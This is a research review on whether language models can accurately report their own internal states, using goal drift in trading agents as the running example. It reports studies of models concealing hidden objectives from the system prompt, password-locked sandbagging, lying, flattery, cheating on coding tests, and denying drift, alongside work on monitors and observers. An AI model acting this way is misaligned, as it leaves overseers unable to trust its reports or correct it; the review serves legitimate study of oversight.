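Suppose a trading agent has drifted into buying oil shares and answers "no" when a researcher asks whether it has left its task. The model may lack the information, with nothing in its activations marking the conflict between the purchases and its instructions. Alternatively, some layers may represent the conflict without the computation that produces the answer using that information. Or the computation may favour "yes" until a late stage, when a tendency to deny drift or an instruction not to disclose it changes the answer to "no".

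A successful classifier shows that the information is present in the model, but not whether the model fails to use it or loses it before the output. Researchers train the classifier separately, so it may detect information that the model never uses. To learn more, they have to examine the layers just before the output, change the question, or train the model to answer it.

### A signal that fades before the answer

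Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can lose information in its later layers. They injected one of nine concepts, such as "bread" or "fear", into layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model. By default, the model denied injections, although its intermediate layers favoured "yes" after an injection.

Converting each layer's activations into word probabilities revealed a difference between runs with and without an injection, starting at about layer 48. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection. The last two or three layers removed most of this difference.

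These intermediate percentages come from applying the model's final conversion step to layers that normally feed into further processing. They are therefore not answers the model was about to give, and the conversion can distort them. The difference between runs with and without an injection is harder to dismiss, because both use the same conversion.

The late layers also carried information about which concept had been injected. The researchers gave the model a numbered list of the concepts, in a new order each time, and read the probability of each number at layer 62. With the most informative prompt, the correct number received 99.9% of the probability for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth", but the readout never identified "cats" or "bread". With the same prompt, the model did no better than chance when asked whether a concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald argue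 that such a readout shows only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

### What a change of wording can recover

If a different prompt produces an accurate report from the same model, the model already had the information. One document raised Qwen's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points. The document argued that language models can introspect and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Documents of similar length about gardening or the history of human introspection helped much less, so neither length nor topic alone explains the effect.

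The same document had the opposite effect on another model. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct "no" answers. Chance is 50%.

| Model | No document | Document on AI introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

A prompt that recovers accurate reports from one model can produce false ones from another. With the document, Llama said "yes" in 97% of trials without an injection. Its accuracy implies that it said "yes" in only about 73% of trials with one.

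A vaguer question worked better still for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the researchers asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without saying what they had done, balanced accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with a page of meaningless filler text. They suggest that questions about tampering may trigger a denial that the model learned in training. But the vague question is also easier, because a model could answer it if the injected concept were active, even with no information about having been altered. For drift, this suggests asking "Which problem are you working on?" as well as "Have you drifted?". Kane and colleagues similarly favour asking people what they were thinking about.

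Nobody has established why the signal fades. Training on human feedback may penalise claims to unusual abilities, or models may have learned from their training text that AI assistants can't introspect. They may also default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test these explanations. Macar and colleagues found "gate" features in Gemma that make "no" the default answer, and these could produce such a pattern.

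The researchers also tested whether the model could detect something closer to a change in its conduct. A copy of Qwen, made broadly misaligned by further training, processed the opening of the conversation, and the researchers then passed its activations to the original model. The probability of "yes" to the introspection questions rose by only 0.8 percentage points on average. It rose by 11.9 points on unrelated questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the small increase is not evidence of detection. This exploratory test suggests that a model that can detect an injected word may not detect a change in disposition.

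### Ratings taken from copies of a conversation

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, studied states that vary in ordinary conversation, using a method close to experience sampling in people. They had Llama-3.2-3B hold 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user on everyday topics such as meal planning and toddler tantrums. They then cut each conversation off after every turn and asked the model to rate its wellbeing, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9.

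They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so the model never saw its earlier ratings and the questions couldn't affect later turns. Psychologists can't do this with people, because interrupting a reader with a thought probe can affect the rest of the session.

To measure each state internally, the researchers had the model answer neutral questions under opposite instructions, which for wellbeing were to be happy or to be sad. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction for wellbeing, and a reply scored higher the further its activations lay towards "happy". They scored the reply that came before the rating question, so the question could not affect the score.

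The model's most likely digit was almost useless as a rating, because it hardly ever changed. For focus, it was the same digit in all 40 conversations at every turn from the fourth to the tenth. Martorell and Bianchi therefore used the probabilities of all ten digits:

weighted rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

Suppose the model gives 6 a probability of 10%, 7 a probability of 70% and 8 a probability of 20%. The weighted rating is 0.6 + 4.9 + 1.6 = 7.1. If the probabilities later change to 5%, 55% and 40%, the weighted rating rises to 7.35, but the most likely digit is still 7, so recording only that digit would miss the change.

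The weighted ratings followed the internal measure fairly well. The table gives rank correlations, which equal 1 if the ratings and the internal scores rank every moment in the same order. The last column, calculated from the fitted slopes, shows how far the rating moved from the strongest steering in one direction to the strongest in the other.

| State | Correlation, all turns | Correlation, first turn | Shift under steering |
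|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.76 | 0.55 | 2.0 points |
| Wellbeing | 0.68 | 0.52 | 1.5 points |
| Impulsivity | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.5 points |
| Focus | 0.40 | 0.26 | 3.2 points |

When the researchers replaced the internal measures with random directions, the correlations fell to between −0.11 and 0.17. Interest and focus both rose during the conversations, on the internal measure and in the ratings, and this shared rise would produce a correlation even if the ratings didn't track the internal measure at a given moment. The first-turn results address this concern, because three of the four correlations were already significant then. The correlation for focus was not, but it was significant at eight of the nine later turns, or six after a correction for multiple tests.

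In the steering test, the researchers added each direction to the model's activations while it rated the same conversations. The ratings changed even though the text did not, so they depended on the activations and not only on the text. But the steering was still active when the model chose its digit, so it may have directly pushed some ratings up or down. The test also doesn't show how much of an ordinary rating comes from the model's state and how much from the tone of the conversation.

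The weighted rating recovers information only for someone who can read the model's probabilities. A user who asks the model how focused it feels still gets the same uninformative digit. Ferrara found that one model's stated confidence was more informative than its yes-or-no answers, which also suggests that a coarse answer format can hide a weak signal.

A low correlation can also mean that there was little to report. Steering towards focus made the wellbeing ratings more accurate. The correlation was 0.85 at the strongest setting and 0.42 at the opposite extreme. The internal wellbeing scores also varied more as the steering increased. A model whose focus barely changed over ten friendly turns would have had little chance to show that it could report a change.

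### Is "focus" the same as staying on task?

The instructions behind the focus measure sound a lot like a description of drift. Martorell and Bianchi told the "focused" version of the model to keep to one coherent thread and avoid tangents, and the "distracted" version to let its attention wander and change topics without finishing a line of thought.

But the distracted version was following its instructions when it wandered, so by the definition of drift it had not drifted. The difference in activations may represent a scattered style or the role of a distracted assistant, and a model can move to the wrong task without either. The models that Yang and colleagues started on an irrelevant problem often worked through it methodically, so such a model might score high on focus while working on the wrong question.

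The researchers also had no record of whether the assistant ever left the topic. It gave brief replies to a user instructed to stay on topic, so departures were probably rare. The correlation of 0.40 therefore describes small variations in conversations that may have stayed entirely on topic. The internal measure accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the focus ratings.

The result did not hold in other sizes of Llama either. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the correlations for wellbeing and interest rose to 0.93 and 0.96, but the correlation for focus was −0.23. Steering that model towards focus still raised its focus rating, so a rating can respond to steering without following the same internal measure in ordinary use. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation for focus was near zero, and steering towards focus lowered the rating. Martorell and Bianchi had tuned their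 instructions for the 3-billion-parameter model, so the internal measure may have been worse in the others.

The method would be more relevant to drift if researchers applied it to runs where they knew when the model had left its task. They could then check whether the weighted rating fell at that point, and would not need the focus measure.

### Training a model to report its own computation

If a model doesn't report a state under any prompt, researchers can try to train it to do so. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) tried to train models to answer questions about their own computation that have exact answers. Some questions were about routing. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. One question, for example, was which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word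 "cat". Other questions were about token entropy, which measures how evenly the model had spread its probability over possible next tokens.

Training changes the model, so it can also change the correct answers. If Geiping had recorded the answers before training, the model would have been learning about an earlier version of itself, which it could do only by guessing from the text. Geiping therefore read each correct answer from the model's current computation during training.

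The table shows results for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a model with 32 experts per layer. The lookup table gives the most common answer for the same word and kind of question, so it needs no information about the particular run.

| Question | Guessing | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest? | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| What was the token entropy? | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
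| What was the likeliest token that did not follow? | Under 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| At which layer did the top prediction settle? | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |
| What share of the weight did the top expert get? | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |

The model learned to answer several questions that the text alone doesn't obviously answer. When the lookup table was wrong, the model was still right about the top expert 44.7% of the time and about entropy 52.3% of the time. But it barely improved on the lookup table for the last two questions. The model did contain the information, since Geiping read it from there, so the training had failed to teach the model to use it in its answers.

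It is less clear that the model had learned to register what had just happened inside it. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how the computer groups its calculations, can send the same text to different experts. When two experts were so nearly tied that rounding could decide between them, the trained model usually named one of the two but could only guess which. It may have learned to work out which expert it would normally use for a word in that context, which would give the right answer in nearly every other case. However, when Geiping artificially changed the routing, the fully trained models' reports stayed above chance, except when a random expert replaced the top one.

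The training transferred poorly to other kinds of self-report. Before training, LFM2.5 reported no injected concepts and gave no false alarms. After training on questions about its predictions, including entropy, it reported 20.6% of injections but gave false alarms on 34.9% of trials without one. It became more likely to claim an injection but no better at telling when there was one. It also became no better at predicting its own behaviour. It is therefore doubtful that training a model to report its routing would teach it to report drift.

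### When behaviour comes before an accurate report

A model can also learn a behaviour long before it can describe it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might choose between two washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other attributes. The researchers gave every character random preferences and never stated them, so the model could learn them only from examples of choices. In a separate conversation, they then asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. It had received no training on this question.

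They used two correlations. The first was between the preferences they had set and those implied by the model's choices, and the second was between the model's choices and its own account of them.

| Training steps | Choices match the set preferences | Report matches the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model acted on its preferences but described them badly, so it clearly had information that its reports made little use of. Atkinson and colleagues traced the difference between this version and a later one to where the model stored the preferences. They had trained the model by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to each layer. When they removed the adapter layer by layer, the later version's choices and reports responded to changes five or six layers earlier than those of the 1,000-step version. The preferences had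 apparently moved to a place where the model's existing mechanisms for describing things could use them.

Two further experiments support this explanation. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model never learned to report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only the later layers left its reports unrelated or opposed to its choices. The researchers also compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. The added weights mattered most for reports at layer 38 in both the accurate and inaccurate models. For choices, they mattered most at layer 38 in the accurate models but at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

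The delay does not always occur. Qwen3-32B's reports did not collapse early in training when it could reason before answering. Writing out its reasoning may help because the model can try some choices in text and then describe them, or because text carries information from late layers back to early ones. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, accurate reports either appeared along with the behaviour or never appeared. The preferences also differ from drift because they are permanent features of the trained model, while drift is a change within one run. But an agent could have the same problem if whatever drives its off-task actions arises in layers too late for its reports to use.

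### Training models to disclose what they know

In some failures, the model has the information in plain text and withholds it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave GPT-4.1 tasks with a hidden second objective in the system prompt and an instruction to keep it confidential. One agent had to book travel for conference visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, although its flights cost far more. When the researchers asked afterwards whether the model had a hidden objective, it always said no.

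They then fine-tuned the model on 770 short examples about school-level facts. In each example, the model answered a question and then, when the user asked, said honestly whether its answer was true. Half of the answers were false. The examples didn't mention secret objectives, but the fine-tuned model admitted to having one almost every time it had one, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

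The training worked best when the model admitted false answers it had itself learned to produce. When the researchers trained it only to admit false answers they had placed in the conversation, it disclosed no details of its objectives in any of the four tasks. The model's beliefs also mattered more than the facts. On difficult questions that GPT-4.1 reliably got wrong, training it to label its answers correctly had little effect on its later honesty, but training it to stand by the wrong answers it believed restored much of the effect. The model seems to have learned to report what it believes, which is what a drift report needs if the model has noticed the drift.

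Part of the improvement may come from the fine-tuned model obeying the system prompt less. It followed the system prompt over a conflicting user request in 61% of cases, down from 72%, and the order to keep the objective secret was in the system prompt. The disclosures also described what the model had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded, and an agent that drifts without being told to has no such instruction to repeat.

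A report also did not require access to the state of the model that had done the work. When the fine-tuned model answered questions about transcripts produced by the original GPT-4.1, it disclosed far more than the original did, although less than it disclosed about its own transcripts. Li and colleagues recovered every detail from Claude Sonnet 4 without training it. They started its answer with a phrase such as "My secret objective is". This method was much less reliable when the prompt also gave Claude an innocent objective to offer as a cover story.

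*Spilling the Beans* leaves open whether such training would help with objectives that a model learns in training rather than from a prompt. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) addresses that case. The researchers train many copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. They then train a single adapter that makes every copy describe its own behaviour, and test it on held-out copies. If a held-out copy describes its behaviour correctly with the adapter, it must contain usable information about that behaviour. But the adapter adds to the model, so the copy might not have been able to describe its behaviour without it.

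### What trained reports show about untrained models

Ferrara's fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-7B reported every test change, while the original model answered "no" every time. This shows that a model of that design can detect and report such changes, but the original may not have been detecting them, because the fine-tuning may have created that ability.

Training can even create the state that the model reports. Geiping found that the correct answers to most kinds of question shifted during training, and suggests that models may reorganise their computation to make it easier to report. Qwen3-32B's preferences moved to earlier layers as its reports improved. In both cases, training changed the states to be reported as well as the quality of the reports.

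Training can damage self-reports too. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers without training it to admit them, and its accuracy at saying whether its answers were true fell from 99% to 72%. A developer who trains an agent heavily on a task might therefore weaken its ability to describe what it is doing, even if the training doesn't reward hiding anything.

A report that a model was trained to give reveals less about the original model when the training closely resembled the test. Geiping trained models on the same kinds of questions used in the tests, so the training could easily have created the ability. GPT-4.1 was trained on a few hundred admissions of factual errors, which could hardly have taught it to find an airline preference in its prompt, so it must already have been able to do that. Prompting offers stronger evidence because it leaves the weights unchanged. Qwen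 improved with the added document, so it already had the ability, even though it seldom showed it in its answers.

None of these experiments looked for information about the drift in a model that had drifted on its own and then denied it. If training on examples of drift made such a model report new cases accurately, that would show that a model can learn to report drift, but not whether it had noticed its drift before the training. The examples could have taught it to recognise off-task text as any other reader would.

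## What else could explain a correct self-report?

Suppose a researcher asks the trading agent that has drifted into oil shares whether it has left its task, and it correctly answers "yes". The agent may not have used any information about its own state. It may have read its purchases in the transcript, as an auditor would, or assumed that any model under so much pressure would drift. It may also be repeating how people talk about losing focus, or it may answer "yes" to most questions of this kind. The table gives a control for detecting each explanation.

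| Explanation | What the agent does | Control |
|---|---|---|
| It reads its transcript | Sees the oil purchases in its own text | Give another model the same text and question |
| It predicts how such a model would behave | Assumes that pressure for profit causes drift | Compare runs with the same pressure, some with drift and some without |
| It repeats learned talk | Gives a familiar account of losing focus | Change the state and check whether the account changes |
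| It says "yes" by habit | Agrees with most questions of this kind | Include runs without drift and unrelated questions with known answers |

A self-report can pass one control and fail another. An agent that just reads its transcript will do well on a mix of runs with and without drift, because only the runs with drift contain oil purchases.

Researchers can also rule out a habitual "yes" by asking a question that can't be answered with yes or no. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which one. OLMo 3 32B chose correctly 89.6% of the time at the best setting, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A preference for certain numbers could still affect the answers.

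However, a model may be able to find the altered sentence without being able to report anything subtler about its computation. Rubin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a network's activations to find the sentence, and it was right 37.2% of the time even when the network's weights were still random. The alteration is evidently easy to detect in the activations.

### Guessing the temperature

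Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give an example of a self-report learned from human writing. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps and said that in one of them it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. They conclude that Gemini was imitating the way human writers describe their work.

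They then asked about sampling temperature, which human self-reports give a language model no example of describing. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a high one it picks unlikely tokens more often. The model receives no record of the setting. When asked to estimate its temperature, Gemini usually denied having one, and sometimes confused it with body temperature.

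Gemini did better when it first wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged its sampling temperature from that sentence. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan chose these examples to illustrate a concept and did not measure accuracy. They count these reports as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which then affected the report.

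*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects that anyone could have made the same inference. The paper compares the model to a person who wakes up, looks at a thermometer reading taken while they slept, and correctly reports a fever. The report is accurate and the person's temperature caused it, but the person has not introspected.

To find out what the reports depended on, Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a "high" temperature after a crazy sentence and a "low" one after a factual sentence, whatever the real temperature was. Three of the four also reported "high" more often when the sentence was about a fictional creature. The models were judging the style of the sentence, which depended far more on the request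 than on the temperature.

In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature and that of other models, whose sentences and prompts they could see. They were no more accurate about themselves than about the other models, but neither kind of judgement was better than guessing. The experiment therefore does not show that an outside reader can match a successful self-report. There is stronger evidence that the reports followed style.

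Song and colleagues propose that introspection requires privileged access. By their definition, a model introspects if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that was right about its drift only 70% of the time would still qualify if no outside reader with that much computation could be right more than 60% of the time.

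### Where could privileged access to drift come from?

Steering gives a model information that no reader of the text has, but ordinary drift does not. An undisturbed model's activations are determined by its weights and the text it has processed, so a second copy that processed exactly the same text would compute the same activations, apart from small rounding differences.

If an outside reader can see all the text in the drifting model's context, including the chain of thought, the model's only possible advantage is its weights. They determine how it interprets the text, what it was likely to write next, and which considerations influenced its choice. A different model might process the same transcript differently and miss some of this. Researchers therefore need to compare self-reports with reports from both other models and another copy of the same model.

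### Do models predict themselves better than others do?

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison between models' predictions of their own behaviour and other models' predictions of it. The researchers fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether an answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained other models on the same data to predict the same answers. In one comparison, a model predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while another model predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions moved towards the new behaviour.

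Binder and colleagues suggested that the models simulate their own answer internally and then report a property of it. The ability failed for long outputs, and the models had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user.

The comparison also doesn't account for similarity between models. A model's behaviour is closer to its own than to any other model's, so it may predict itself well for the same reason that it would predict a very similar model well. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for how similar two models' internal predictions were. It compared models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities they assigned to sentences. A model's judgements followed its own probabilities no better than expected from similarity alone.

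Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, and attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions. But Lindsey does not think these results show that a model is explicitly aware of how it processes information.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without special training predicted themselves better, on average, than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a word the model would soon write or the choice it would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning, and working out which of several similar questions had produced its answer. But the researchers compared each model with the average of the others, so a very similar model might have done as well.

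This ability may not extend to a model's general habits. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained models from four families to predict their own answers to individual prompts. The models improved at this, but not at describing how they tend to behave across situations. A model trained to predict its next trade might therefore still be unable to say whether it tends to give in to pressure. Both abilities also differ from noticing drift, because a model can correctly predict that it would drift and still fail to notice when it does.

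### Labels that the text gives away

Ji-An and colleagues tested self-reports more directly, by having models predict labels derived from their own activations. They recorded a Llama model's activations as it read short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. They then split the descriptions into two labeled groups according to how far the activations lay along a chosen direction. In a fresh prompt, the model saw labeled examples and had to predict the label of a new description. It did better than chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

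Singh and colleagues suspected that the model could work out the labels from the descriptions. In one version of the test, the direction came from an activation classifier trained to separate ethical from unethical actions, so the model could succeed by judging the ethics of each description. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier, which produced a direction that still described the model's activations but had no obvious meaning. With this direction, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

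In another version, the direction was one along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers for this version on only the words' initial representations, from before the model had processed the words together. These classifiers matched or exceeded the model's accuracy.

They found the same problem in a study of conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt, such as a prompt stating that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict labels that reflected which belief was stronger inside it. Classifiers that saw only two names from each example, such as "Paris" and "Rome", matched or outperformed the model. On one set of labels for Gemma-3-27B, the classifiers reached up to 57% accuracy, compared with 48% for the model.

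The classifiers show that the model didn't need access to its activations, but it may still have used them. The results with shuffled labels are also hard to interpret, because a meaningless direction may be difficult to learn from a few examples even with that access. But passing a test is not evidence of privileged access if a reader of the text can pass it too. A drift test has the same weakness if every run with drift mentions oil and no other run does.

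### Neurofeedback with a fixed sentence

In neurofeedback, people learn to regulate their brain activity by watching a signal derived from it. For example, a person may try to enlarge a circle that grows as their brain activity approaches a certain pattern, without knowing what the pattern is. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this to language models. They showed a model labelled sentences, asked it to write a new sentence that matched a label, and found that its activations moved in the expected direction.

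Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, point out that a model asked to produce "moral" activations could do so by writing an obviously kind sentence. They therefore had the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, a classifier for a property such as positive sentiment scored the model's activations from 0 to 100, and the model received the score. It had to raise the score without being told what the score measured.

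The score rewarded positive activations in some sessions and negative ones in others, and in a third set it was random. A model that could control its activations should have moved them in opposite directions in the first two cases. In the sentiment test at the middle layer, the activations became more positive in all three cases. Across four Llama and Qwen models and three datasets, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

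This is evidence against reliable control of activations, but not against monitoring, since a model might detect a state that it can't change. The test is also much harder than correcting drift, because a drifting agent can return to its task by writing something different, which Aoki and colleagues prevented.

### Reports that follow the wrong signal

A model trained on accurate self-reports can learn to detect something that usually accompanies a state instead of the state itself. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls it "causal bypassing" when an intervention produces an accurate report that does not depend on the state it describes. For example, if a developer trains agents to report drift, and most of the examples with drift are long, the agents may learn to report drift in any long run.

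Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tested for this with simple signals whose true values they could measure. They trained small models to report, for instance, how active a neuron had been at a given word. On ordinary text, the reports were highly accurate. But when they replaced the neuron's activity with a different value, the reports often didn't match the new value. For neurons in late layers, the reports were no better than chance unless the word was close to the question.

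The models had learned to estimate the neuron's activity from other information. When Tang and colleagues added examples with replaced neuron values to the training, the models' reports tracked the neuron's activity much more closely. The reports also became more accurate on unaltered text, especially text unlike the training data. A report based on other information may therefore fail when conditions change, which is a serious weakness for drift reports. Researchers can test for this by changing the model's state while keeping the usual cues the same, or by comparing equally long runs with and without drift.

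### Must a model represent its state as a state?

Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. They also require second-order computation, in which one part of the computation represents another as its own state. A first-order representation is about the task, such as an agent's representation of oil companies as heavy emitters. A representation that the agent's own view of the goal has changed would be second-order.

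All of a model's computation uses its activations, so a report isn't introspective just because it uses them. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its own representation of the review's sentiment, but we wouldn't call this introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the distinction between using activations and introspecting on them to one in programming. Ordinary programs use values stored in memory, while "reflective" programs can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

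Accuracy alone can't show what kind of process produced a report, even in Singh and colleagues' three-way injection test. An agent could answer "yes" by comparing its purchases with its instructions, without representing anything about its own state.

Singh and colleagues therefore call for experiments in which the two kinds of process would produce different results, together with evidence from inside the model. For example, removing one component might stop an agent from reporting its own drift but leave it able to do the task and to recognise drift in another agent's transcript. That would suggest that the agent has a separate mechanism for monitoring itself.

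Atkinson and colleagues look for a different kind of internal evidence, asking whether a model's decisions and its reports about them share computational structure. Shared structure would tie the report to what produced the decision. It could make the report more trustworthy without showing that the model represents its state as a state. But a separate monitor could meet Singh and colleagues' requirement and still be wrong about what caused the drift.

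### The case for a weaker definition

Comșa and Shanahan require only that a report accurately describe an internal state and that the state cause the report. The state may do so through text the model has written. They note that on some theories, people also learn about their own minds using the methods they use to understand others. If so, a strict requirement of privileged access would exclude much of what we ordinarily call self-knowledge.

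The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish give a related definition, which requires a system to represent its current mental states in a way that it can use to control its behaviour. This definition suits drift because it concerns what a model can do with the information. An agent that recognised its drift and used that information to return to its task could satisfy the definition, although whether a model's states count as mental is debatable.

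In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that such definitions are too broad because they also cover self-regulation in systems that nobody thinks can introspect. Zakharova also argues that a person who introspects can't be mistaken about whose mental state it is, but a model that reads a transcript can. The newer trading models that took over from GPT-4o mini could have made this mistake. If one had reported "I drifted", it would have been right about the portfolio but wrong about which model had drifted.

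Whether that mistake matters depends on the purpose of the report. Someone supervising the fund mainly needs to know that the portfolio no longer serves its goal, and a model can learn that by reading. A researcher who wants to know whether models have access to their own states can't accept the same report as evidence that they do. The weaker definition is reasonable for supervision as long as nobody uses it to claim that models have this access.

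### Does the self-report beat an outside reader?

An accurate report of drift is useful even if the model produces it by reading its own transcript. But a supervisor could also give the transcript to another model, so the self-report needs some advantage over that model's report, such as better accuracy or lower cost.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) made the comparison for several kinds of misbehaviour, including lying under pressure, flattering users and cheating on coding tests. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a new role, the "observer", which shares weights with the model's normal role, the assistant. They trained the observer to answer questions about the assistant and checked its answers against what the assistant did. They also trained two other models on the same data.

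| Who judges the assistant's behaviour | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant, asked a follow-up question | 0.776 |
| An outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| The assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| The trained observer | 0.907 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the same data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the same data | 0.647 |

Without training, the self-report was worse than the outside reader's judgement, and the trained observer did better than both. Two other models gained much less from the same data, so the trained observer's advantage may partly come from sharing the assistant's weights. But those models also scored below an outside reader with no such training, so they may just have been weaker judges. If so, the gap between 0.907 and 0.684 overstates the value of shared weights.

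The observer's lead also disappeared when the judges reasoned and then stated a probability. The observer scored 0.823, and GLM-5.3, a much larger outside model, scored 0.822. The researchers suspect that a single stated probability loses information that the token probabilities contain. They also ran the assistant without a chain of thought, which made the task harder for the outside reader. None of the tests measured gradual goal drift, and the cheating test had only 40 cases.

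A self-report that is only as accurate as an outside reader's judgement may still be worth having because it takes little computation. The model has already processed its transcript and only has to answer a follow-up question, while an outside reader has to process the whole run. On one of the tests, GLM-5.3 wrote an average of about 6,000 tokens per judgement.

However, a drifting model may repeat the mistake that caused its drift. Ou gave models a false belief about their request, and they misquoted the request when asked about it. An outside reader with the original text would have had no reason to make this error. A self-report may therefore be less accurate than an outside reader's judgement, yet still catch some cases that the reader misses. A supervisor who can use both should measure how much adding the self-report improves on the outside reader's judgement alone.

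## What would a well-controlled test of drift reports look like?

To measure what a self-report adds, researchers need to record drift independently, collect the agent's own reports, and have an outside reader judge the same runs. No published study appears to combine all three steps, though researchers have tried most of them separately, often on events other than drift.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, compared volunteered and prompted reports by adding hints to multiple-choice questions for 11 models. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Without instructions about hints, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. When instructed to check for and report hints, they mentioned one in every trial that contained one, but they also appeared to report one in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. When Mehta asked the uninstructed models afterwards whether they had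 noticed a hint, they answered "yes" 99.4% of the time.

The pattern resembles that of readers who report little mind wandering until someone asks, but there are reasons to be cautious about the figures. Mehta gives no false-alarm rate for the follow-up question, so the 99.4% may partly reflect the models' readiness to agree. A breakdown of the outcomes also lists 317 trials in which a model followed the hint and then denied seeing it, far more than a 99.4% rate allows. Mehta searched the responses for words such as "hint" and "metadata", so a response such as "I see no hints" could have counted as a false alarm.

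Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. After each result, they copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful, so the question never appeared in the original run. When the tool was failing, the agents in the copies called its results useless 97–100% of the time.

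The table compares these experiments with three described earlier.

| Study | What there was to report | Reports collected | Main gap for a test of drift reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | Goal drift in trading agents | The agent's stated goal at the end of some runs | No outside reader |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Off-topic text under steering | Volunteered, with and without an instruction | No thought probes or outside reader |
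| Mehta | Misleading hints | Volunteered, instructed and prompted | No drift |
| Zhang and colleagues | Useless search results | Answers from copies | No drift or outside reader |
| Ferrara | Altered activations | Answers to direct questions | No drift, and no usable volunteered reports |

### The task and the drift score

The stock-trading simulation is a good starting point, with the quarterly drift score that Menon and colleagues used.

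The researcher then needs a rule to decide which runs have drifted. In one experiment, Menon and colleagues counted an agent as following its assigned goal if its drift score averaged below 0.2 over ten quarters. In another, they counted it as having switched goals if the average was above 0.8. Almost no agent in the second experiment had an intermediate score, but agents that keep old holdings while investing new money correctly easily could.

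One possible rule would label a run as drifted if the score stays above 0.5 for three quarters in a row, and as on task if it never rises above 0.2. The researcher should report runs that meet neither condition as a separate group, because dropping them would leave only the easy cases. An agent that takes over a drifted portfolio would need a few quarters to sell what it inherited before scoring begins.

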